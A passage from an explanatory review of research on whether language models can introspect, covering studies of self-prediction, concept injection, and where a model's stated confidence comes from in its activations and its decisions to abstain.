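A poor match also does not prove that the model has no internal signal of whether its answers are right. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.554), but a probe of its activations distinguished them fairly well on the same questions (0.805). The probe result does not show whether the stated confidence draws on that information weakly or not at all. Results also depend on the prompt, as with SmolVLM, which rarely gave a number, and on thresholds, as with the models that would not delegate.

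## Whether self-reports use anything an outside reader lacks

Researchers have tested in two ways whether a model's self-reports use information about the model or only the visible text. Some studies give an outsider the same text, or train it on the same facts, and check whether the model describes itself more accurately than the outsider describes it. Others alter the model's activations but leave the text unchanged, so that no reader could detect the alteration, and ask the model whether it notices anything.

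### A second model reads the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared an outside reader with DeepSeek R1-32B, a downloadable model that reasons in writing before it answers. They asked DeepSeek 270 questions, mostly about facts and mathematics, and had it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. They controlled how long it reasoned by appending "Wait" if it stopped early and cutting it off when it reached its token limit. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, the extra reasoning hardly improved the answers but made the stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

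The reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It listed every candidate answer in DeepSeek's reasoning and then predicted which one DeepSeek would give. Podolak and Verma took the probability it assigned to each candidate and computed the entropy:

reader's uncertainty = −Σ p(candidate) · log p(candidate)

A reader that gives Cambridge 90 percent and London 10 percent has an entropy of 0.47 bits, against 1 bit for an even split. After DeepSeek had reasoned for about 3,400 tokens, the reader's uncertainty identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

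Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no internal sense of uncertainty it can consult directly, and that its percentage summarises the alternatives it has written down. The reader test supports the weaker conclusion that someone who can read all of this one model's reasoning can judge its answers about as reliably without the percentage. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, and their nearly equal AUROCs don't show that they relied on the same information. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and a printed sample of its reasoning includes "I'm pretty confident about that." Such a remark might express an internal signal, which the reader would then be using too. On factual questions, DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.66 even when it had no reasoning to draw on, although a sense of how hard each question was could explain that.

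### Whether models know their own probabilities

Another model can also serve as the outsider by answering the same questions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used 21 downloadable models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters to test whether a model's opinions about sentences follow the probabilities it assigns to them. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's direct preference:

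direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and computed its preference in the same way from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2".

If a model consults its own probabilities when asked for a preference, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers could match its own probabilities better even if it didn't consult them. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of another version. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded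 0.25. The researchers repeated the test with a choice between two next words, including some in nonsense sentences and random strings, where there was no right answer that could make the models agree. Again, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models.

The models answered most of the grammar items correctly by either method, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. But the questions were about English, not about the model. A model can use its knowledge of grammar to judge which sentence is better, so it has no reason to consult how likely it would be to write either one. The study therefore shows that models don't answer such questions from their own probabilities by default, but it leaves open what they could do if asked about themselves. A user who asks "is this answer right?" is also asking about the world, and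 can't assume that the reply reflects the answer's log-probability.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

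The advantage was limited. In predicting some properties of their replies, mostly long ones, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers, the kind of influence that Eftekharizadeh's models left out of their explanations. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may succeed by self-simulation, internally computing the reply it would give and then identifying the property. That would explain the failures on long replies, which a model probably can't compute in the single pass available before it answers.

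The study of grammar judgements casts doubt on the comparison between two models. Two models that learn the same facts during fine-tuning can still differ in everything they learned before it, and the second may predict the first badly for that reason alone.

The newer *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and downloadable models without fine-tuning them. The models had to predict, with no written reasoning, the word they would write at a given position from first to tenth, or the option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. In two further tasks, a model had to identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced its reply, and guess a secret word from clues it had written. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). But the other models were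 not closely similar to the ones they predicted, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

Naphade and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary assigned words. The model then became better at predicting its first word when asked, although its training had not included that question. An outsider could not guess an arbitrary word from the prompt, but the learned association between prompt and word could produce both the reply and the prediction without any self-examination.

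### Labels taken from the activations

Some researchers test whether a model can report a quantity inside itself. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations on short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loved or hated her. They fitted a direction in the activations and labelled each description by where its activations fell along that direction. Then they showed the model some labelled descriptions and had it predict the labels of new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which Ji-An's group interpreted as the model monitoring its own activations.

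Singh and colleagues tested whether the model needed its activations. In the original study, the direction came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, so the labels largely separated bad actions from acceptable ones, and a model could learn that pattern from the descriptions alone. Singh and colleagues instead trained the probe on scrambled labels, which produced a direction that was just as real a feature of the activations but did not track wrongdoing. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the more common label.

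Other labels came from the directions along which the activations vary most, without reference to wrongdoing. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer processes them. This classifier had information only about which words the description contained, yet it did as well as the model or better.

Singh and colleagues also found that a classifier did better than the models in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models read a false claim that contradicted what they had learned. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly one of the two competing facts showed up in their activations. Gemma 3 27B predicted the level for the learned fact with 48 percent accuracy, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as France and Rome, reached 57 percent. For Llama 3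 70B, a larger model from Meta, the figures were 46 and 50 percent. These controls show that the published successes don't require privileged access, though Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have it.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey avoids clues in the text by planting the state himself. His method, concept injection, is a form of steering:

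1. He chose 50 words at random. For each one, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. As the model read the question and wrote its reply, he added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer.
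4. Another model graded the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported noticing something before it mentioned the word.

The design follows from Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and an internal representation of being in the reported state. He checks accuracy by comparing the concept the model names with the one he injected. Only the injection differs between trials, so a report that changes with it is grounded. For internality, the model must report the thought before writing the word, since afterwards it could have read the word in its own output. For the last criterion, he asks a yes-or-no question, because a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself make the model say "yes".

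Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below 20 percent.

At low injection strengths, the model usually failed to notice anything. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its reply, as when it wrote that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean". At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, which became confused. To test whether injections simply make the model say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

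Models that had completed only pretraining, the initial training on text, often reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected, and none did better on trials with an injection than expected from its false-alarm rate. The ability to report injections therefore seems to depend on later training.

### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

An injected vector makes a model more likely to write the concept's name whether or not the model detects the injection, so a correct name may be an effect of the steering. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this on two downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 32 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer.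 Neither reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

The wrong guesses show little sign of partial access to the injected concept, which would tend to produce near misses. "Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one, at 21 percent. The rest tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

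Lederman and Mahowald then changed identification without changing detection much by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results fit a model that quickly detects something unusual and then produces the most readily available word, unless continued steering pushes it towards the right one. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may know that something affected them but invent what it was.

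Their controls also suggest that the detection rate overstates actual detection. At many layers, Qwen, when injected, claimed that a different model had been injected as often as it claimed this about itself. At those layers the injection seems to make Qwen answer yes to any question of this type, which Lindsey's unrelated questions would not have revealed. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29 percent of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 percent. It still claimed that it had been injected more often than it made either of these claims, so an effect remains at some layers.

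A model can also deny an injection even though its activations carried a signal of it through most of the layers. Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which the model coherently denied an injection and checked which word the activations favoured at each layer. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers brought them back down.

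### Prompt manipulations mistaken for injections

Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, and accuracy can't show which of them the model detects. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but put sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" before the question.

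In the first test, the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on normal trials, but it reported one on 11 percent of trials with an injection and 48 percent of trials with a manipulated prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections well above chance, but they also labelled many prompt manipulations as injections.

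The researchers then described all three possibilities and let the model choose among them. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injected thought" | Model answers "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

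The model reported an injection more than twice as often when a vector had been injected as when the prompt had been manipulated. Most of that difference arose because it reported interference of any kind more often when a vector was present. When it did report interference, it attributed the interference to an injection in 52 percent of trials with a real injection and 38 percent of trials with a manipulated prompt. With the main wording, the model performed near chance, and the other models also failed.

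This failure is odd because a careful reader could have identified the manipulated trials from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues had the models answer with a single digit, which gave them no room to reason about what they had read. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the reports track injections in particular, but weaker evidence about what the models could work out with more time.

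Claude did not take this test, because outsiders could not inject vectors into it. Lindsey had run a related experiment, injecting a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models he tested could repeat the sentence and name the injected concept well above chance. So they could distinguish the injected concept from the text when he asked about each in turn, which is easier than deciding where an unexplained disturbance came from.

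Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They count a model's detection of a change in its own activations as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. Both sides accept that a change inside the model can affect its report without first appearing in the text.

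### How an internal change reaches the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues traced part of this route in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). According to Zou and colleagues' summary, some components act as gates that produce the default answer, "no", and an injection activates earlier components, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Macar's group worked partly with a separately trained approximation of the model, as in the study of addition, and used another model to grade the replies.

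Zou and colleagues avoided both. They showed models a list of ten words, injected a vector at one word or at none, and had the model answer with the word's label or "none". They scored only the first token, so the model could not use its own output for clues. Averaged over six labelling schemes, Gemma 3 12B identified the right word in 66 percent of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. These figures apply to easy cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best. With no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials, a much weaker record than Claude's.

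Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, the parallel units through which a model moves information between positions. In each model, they found a set of 32 heads, 3 to 4 percent of the total, that influences whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer influence which position it names. When they replaced the first set's activations with those from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even when the later heads still carried the location. A model can therefore represent the correct location internally and still report no change. When they replaced the activations of the two sets with those from runs with injections at different words, the model usually named the position carried by the later heads.

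Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how much information a model has and how much it reports. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been altered. They also used a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answered.

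| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was almost fully available, but the model could not report any of it. It learned to report it later in pretraining, with no training on introspection. Moving the injection from the first layer to a slightly later one lowered the released model's accuracy from 89.6 to 37.7 percent.

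The probe also worked on an untrained network with random weights, though much less well, with 37 percent accuracy. The network's architecture alone causes an injection to leave a trace that spreads to later positions. Rubin and colleagues infer that to name the altered sentence, a model may only need to learn to use an easily accessible trace, not have a general ability to inspect its own computation. They don't show that the model relies on the same trace as the probe.

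The two studies got different results with random vectors. Zou and colleagues found that their models performed below chance with random vectors of matched size, and concluded that the size of a disturbance doesn't explain the reports. In Rubin's study, OLMo was right in 89.6 percent of trials, half of which used random vectors. Even if it was right in every trial with a real concept, it must have located at least 79 percent of the random vectors. Rubin's group applied a vector four times the typical size of the activations to a whole sentence, while Zou's group altered single words, so large, widespread disturbances may be detectable whatever they contain.

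### Whether a report has to come from a state about a state

Even a model that could always tell injections from manipulated prompts might not be introspecting by Singh and colleagues' strict standard. They apply the same standard to self-simulation. The model has privileged access to the reply it computes internally, which an outsider who sees only the prompt can't see. But it infers a property of the reply from the reply itself, not from any representation of its own processing.

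Singh and colleagues draw an analogy with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. They propose several signs that a model does something like the latter. If a model has a signal that means "my processing is abnormal", the signal should respond to different kinds of abnormality, be used for other purposes such as hedging, and be separable from simpler cues such as activations of unusual size. None of these signs would be conclusive, and they concede that they have no direct test.

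Singh and colleagues also set aside a weaker view, on which people infer what they know about themselves. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves with the same methods they use on others. The philosopher Alex Byrne holds that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, to learn whether you think it will rain, you think about the weather. Singh and colleagues say that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve and is not what people mean when they claim that models have introspective awareness.

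A model that interprets its own text, as Carruthers describes, has no advantage over another reader, but a model that follows Byrne's method can have one. For example, the model that has learned the wrong date for a battle finds that the date fits what it has learned. It then says it is very sure, which correctly reports its own commitment. A better-informed reader would see that the date is wrong and might expect the model to doubt it. The model judges its commitment better than this reader because it consults what it has learned, and doing so requires no state that is about another state.

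Byrne's method would therefore be enough to tell a user whether a model stands by its answer. It would also help the user judge whether the answer is right, to the extent that the model's knowledge is good. It can't reveal why the model gave the answer, which might be that a supposed expert favoured it. To explain that, the model would have to interpret its own behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, or have access to the process that produced the answer. The strict condition matters most for critiques presented as explanations of where an answer came from.

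### From planted vectors to confidence and critique

The injection experiments show that activations can change what a model reports about itself without first changing the text. But researchers make the injections large, tune them until models notice, and usually tell the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

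These detectors may not register an ordinary mistake as unusual. A model that has learned a wrong date retrieves it the same way as a right one, and nothing foreign enters its activations. So a model's response to planted vectors is no evidence that it has a signal of its own mistakes, or that such a signal would affect its stated confidence.

A critique requires more than detecting a problem, because it has to say what is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that a model could detect a problem but then name whichever fault came most readily, as "apple" did for Qwen. A reader would see a specific, fluent criticism but could not tell which part of it rested on the model's internal computation.

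Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-critique because it concerns an answer the model has apparently already given. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgment therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The second judgment was false, since the model had not written the word in either case. The model seems to have checked whether the word fitted what it had been computing, without knowing where the word came from. Even this check needs the earlier activations, which are lost when a user pastes an old answer into a new conversation.

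## Tracing where a stated confidence comes from inside the model

The injection experiments used signals that researchers had planted, but a user who asks how sure a model is wants to know about a signal the model produced itself. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, without reasoning. The model had answered 77 percent of the 7,858 questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the ratings carried some information about correctness.

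### Two hypotheses about when confidence forms

Under the hypothesis the researchers call just-in-time computation, a model does not assess its confidence until the prompt asks for it, then works out a rating from the question and the answer. Under the hypothesis they call cached retrieval, the model evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

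The order of the prompt makes it possible to tell the hypotheses apart. The question and answer come first, followed by a line break (the post-answer token), the instructions about confidence classes, and finally the word "Confidence" with a colon. We can call that colon the reporting token, because the model computes its rating from the activations there. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the instructions can't affect the activations at the post-answer token. If those activations hold a confidence signal that influences the rating, the signal formed before the request for a rating.

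The prompt does contain one earlier hint, because it opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, and a model might have learned that a judgement usually follows. The model is also rereading its answer instead of writing it, and the text before the answer has changed, because the prompt that originally produced the answers began with the confidence instructions. This change undercuts the researchers' claim that rereading makes no difference because the same text always produces the same activations. The experiments therefore concern a signal that forms as the model reads an answer back, though it is reasonable to extrapolate that the same signal forms when a model answers a question in an ordinary conversation.

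### Changing the activations after the answer

To make a vector for steering the rating, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and over 25 it had rated "No chance", then took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. On 200 other questions, they added or subtracted the vector at one position and one layer at a time, scaled to 6 or 15 percent of the activations' usual size.

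Adding the vector at the post-answer token raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the reporting token, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order fits a signal that forms just after the answer and then moves to where the model produces its rating. Steering had no effect at the token right after the post-answer token or at an earlier colon in the instructions. Steering at the last token of the answer also worked, but the researchers set that result aside because a change there might alter the answer's content as well as any evaluation of it.

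They then used patching on 200 questions with high ratings. Overwriting the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other trials pushed the confidence down to the lowest class and changed the rating every time. Restoring the original activations at the post-answer token alone, at layer 25, recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. For example, if the rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, it would return to about 0.27. Restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4 percent). Restoring the reporting token at late layers recovered almost everything, because the model converts those activations directly into the rating.

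To test whether a position is necessary for the confidence ratings, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at that position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings at the post-answer token, most of all at layer 25, and at the reporting token after layer 30. It made no difference at a control token between the two.

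These results could also occur if the post-answer token held only the content of the answer and the model later worked out a rating from it. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between trials without changing the text. They put the post-answer activations from a question with a low rating into a trial with a high rating, or the reverse. The rating moved towards that of the donor, most strongly at layer 26. They also swapped activations between trials with similar ratings to measure the disruption caused by inserting foreign activations, and the shifts from the high-low swaps were larger. These same-confidence swaps were a control, like the scrambled labels in Eftekharizadeh's study.

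The researchers also checked whether their changes kept the activations close to natural ones. By one of their two measures, the stronger steering moved the activations slightly outside the range that covers 90 percent of natural differences between trials, although they describe all the shifts as within it. Changes of the same size at the neighbouring token had no effect on the rating, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of the steering.

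Questions with low ratings are often obscure, so the activations used in the swaps may carry the obscurity of the question along with any judgement of the answer. The patching experiment helps a little here, because the rating fell sharply while the question stayed in place, so the rating can't depend on the question alone. But an overwritten answer is close to gibberish, which is easier to reject than a plausible mistake.

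In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, had answered wrongly. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and kept everything else the same. The models' tendency to give a high confidence rating rose in some cases, barely changed in others, and fell sharply in others still. In these models, at least, stated confidence depends on the answer as well as the question, but a correct answer doesn't reliably raise it.

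### Blocking the route from answer to rating

If Gemma computed its confidence when asked, the reporting token would need information from the question and the answer. The researchers tested this by setting chosen attention weights to zero, which stops one position from using information from another, and counting how many ratings changed. Blocking the reporting token's attention to the question and the answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token.

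However, cutting the reporting token off from the post-answer token had no effect either. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lay between the two, and information could pass through any of them. The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time over 500 trials. With this prompt, cutting the reporting token off from the post-answer token changed about 21 percent of ratings, compared with about 10 percent for the control, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. Cutting the post-answer token off from the answer changed about 20 percent, with a peak at layers 22 to 28. Information thus passes from the answer to the post-answer token and then, some layers later, to the reporting token.

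With the original long prompt, the researchers could still test the post-answer token by blocking every later token at once.

| What later tokens could not draw on | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| The post-answer token | 20% |
| The last token of the answer | 50% |
| The last token of the answer, except through the post-answer token | 20% |
| The whole answer | 70% |
| The whole answer, except through the post-answer token | 40% |

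Access through the post-answer token removed three fifths of the damage from blocking the last answer token, but less than half of the damage from blocking the whole answer. The rest of the information must normally take other routes. Most of the tokens on those routes belong to the instructions, where the model has already begun to process the request. The experiments therefore rule out the simplest on-request account, in which everything is calculated at the reporting token from the question and answer, but they don't rule out some calculation on request at the tokens in between. The researchers call the early signal the dominant pathway and allow for others. That description fits the figures for the last answer token better than those for the whole answer.

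A model may evaluate its answer before anyone asks it to, without doing so in preparation for a later request. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now because it will be useful later, from breadcrumbs, where computation that helps with the current token also happens to help later. Small models such as GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, and larger ones showed more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting upcoming words than directly useful features did. Neither study looked at confidence, but an evaluation of an answer could well be a breadcrumb. What people write after an answer often depends on whether it was right, so the evaluation would immediately help a model predict the text that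 follows.

### More than log-probabilities

The interventions show where the signal is and when it forms. To test whether this signal merely repeats the answer's log-probabilities, the researchers tried to predict stated confidence from both. They used six log-probability measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over the answer's tokens, and the values for its first and last tokens. They scored each prediction by R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that it accounts for. The paper reports several R² values, which refer to different things.

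| Share of variance in stated confidence | What accounts for it |
|---|---|
| 4.9% | Mean log-probability, when the model gave its rating in the same run as its answer |
| 8.4% | Mean log-probability, when the model rated its answer in a new prompt |
| 10% | All six log-probability measures together |
| 38% | What post-answer activations at layer 40 add to the six measures |
| About 75% | Post-answer activations alone, in a separate fit |
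| About 20% | Activations just before the answer, in that same separate fit |

The paper's main text presents the 38 percent as everything the activations explain, but the appendix shows that it is only what they add to the log-probabilities. Together, the activations and the six measures explained about 48 percent. The separate fit used a different penalty against overfitting, which probably accounts for much of the gap between 48 and 75 percent.

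The gain also peaks at layer 40, well after the layers where interventions on the post-answer token changed the rating, so some of what the probe picks up there may come too late to affect the rating. Probes could also predict confidence at positions where steering had no effect, such as the token after the post-answer token.

The information that stated confidence carries beyond the log-probabilities does not necessarily make it a better guide to correctness. Gemma's mean log-probability again separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did. The additional variance could reflect how well the model judges the answer to fit the question, as the researchers propose, but it could also reflect the topic or how familiar the names are. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives another interpretation in its title.

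### First-order and second-order accounts

The researchers interpret these results with a theory of human confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who must say whether something is moving left or right. An internal quantity X_act sums up the evidence behind the choice: the person says "right" if it is positive and "left" otherwise. Another quantity, X_conf, supplies the evidence for confidence, which is the probability that the choice was correct given X_conf and the choice itself. Three accounts differ in how the quantities are related:

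- First-order: X_conf = X_act. The same evidence produces the choice and the confidence.
- Post-decisional: X_conf = X_act + X_new. More evidence arrives after the choice.
- Second-order: X_conf and X_act are separate noisy samples of the same situation, correlated to some degree. The person infers from X_conf, and from what they chose, how good the evidence behind the choice probably was.

Fleming and Daw compare second-order confidence to judging somebody else's decision. An observer who sees the same scene from another angle has their own evidence and also learns from the other person's choice. If the two people's evidence is perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order account reduces to the first-order one.

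With two options, first-order confidence can't fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other option would have led the person to choose it. The other two accounts allow lower values, and so allow error detection. Only the second-order account treats the choice itself as evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, X_conf was exactly neutral, but confidence after the choice was around 0.7 because choices of this kind were usually right.

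The account also predicts that people will better distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones if they rate their confidence after answering rather than before. An earlier experiment with anagrams found this, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same improvement in two more experiments. The second-order model's other prediction, that overall confidence would be lower after answering, held in only one of those two.

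In a language model, the log-probabilities correspond to X_act. The DeepMind researchers favour the second-order account partly because the post-answer activations explain so much that the log-probabilities don't. Their other reason is that steering, patching and averaging out the activations at the pre-answer token all left the rating unchanged. That token is the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer. If confidence were a readout of the process that selected the answer, they argue, changing the activations there should have changed the rating.

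Neither reason is decisive. The pre-answer token gives probabilities only for the first token of the answer, and the answer in these experiments was already fixed, so intervening at that token could not change the text that followed. The extra variance also fits the post-decisional account. By the post-answer token, the model can use the complete answer, most of which did not exist when it chose the first word, and that is new evidence in Fleming and Daw's sense.

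To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment would have to show that making a choice affects the model's confidence in it. The researchers cite earlier work in which choosing an answer inflated a model's confidence in that answer, but none of their own experiments isolates this effect. Their results are still evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which stated confidence would closely follow the log-probabilities.

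First-order signals in models can nevertheless help predict whether an answer is right. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* tested models on two-choice questions about images, such as which patch had the higher contrast. Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen 2.5 7B was more often right when the gap between the scores of its two possible answers was larger. As the images became easier, the gap grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones. All three of Fleming and Daw's accounts produce this pattern, so it can't show which one applies. The finding does show that the process of choosing an answer can hold information about whether that answer is right, beyond how hard the question is, whether or not the model's stated confidence uses it.

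### Confidence and the decision not to answer

If a model forms confidence signals without being asked for a rating, it might also use them for something else. Four of the DeepMind researchers and Daw tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also from March 2026. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

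They measured the model's confidence in two ways before giving it the option to abstain. Stated confidence came from a separate prompt that showed the model its own answer. Calibrated confidence was the probability the model gave to the answer it chose, rescaled to match its accuracy using a fit on other questions.

GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64 to 69 percent. Its calibrated confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant material on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77 percent, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer. When the researchers told it to abstain below a given confidence, it followed the instruction loosely. When its calibrated confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was 46 percent.

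For causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28 percent of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, pushing its activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. They estimated that 67 percent of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and the real answers, and 26 percent from changing how much confidence the model required to answer.

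The size of this effect is less surprising given how the vector was made. It comes from contrasting trials in which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining with trials in which the two were close. The vector therefore contains the model's leaning towards abstention as well as its confidence in the answer, so adding it should change how often the model abstains. The experiment shows that this direction in the activations controls the decision, but it can't show that the decision depends on a sense of confidence separate from that leaning.

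Stated confidence offers better evidence for a separate signal, because the model produced it in a different run, without the option to abstain. It separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. Yet in all four models it improved predictions of when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence and difficulty. The two confidence measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Some of what influences stated confidence evidently also influences the decision to abstain, although it is a weak guide to whether the answer is right.

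The researchers then looked for both measures in Gemma's activations at the pre-answer token. At layer 37, a probe explained 39 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 percent in calibrated confidence. Calibrated confidence could not account for 27 of those 39 percentage points, and stated confidence could not account for 45 of the 58. The researchers conclude that the two measures are partial and largely separate readouts of a richer internal state. That state had little to do with correctness, since a probe trained to predict whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

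Differences between the tasks probably explain most of why this result seems to conflict with the trivia study. In that study, activations at the pre-answer token held little information about stated confidence, and changing them had no effect. In the multiple-choice test, the model had processed all four options before it reached the pre-answer token and could already have evaluated them. At the end of the question, before the options, the probes could predict neither measure. The trivia questions had no options, so the model did not yet have an answer to evaluate at the pre-answer token.

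The two results also concern different claims. In the abstention study, the researchers predicted stated confidence from the pre-answer activations, but they did not alter those activations and then ask for a rating. The rating came from a separate run, which received the earlier answer as text and none of the earlier activations. Those activations therefore can't have caused the rating, and calling it a "readout" of them is loose. The model may have evaluated the same options similarly both times. Altering the pre-answer activations on multiple-choice questions and asking for a rating in the same run would test whether the model uses them for the rating.

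### Other models and models that reason

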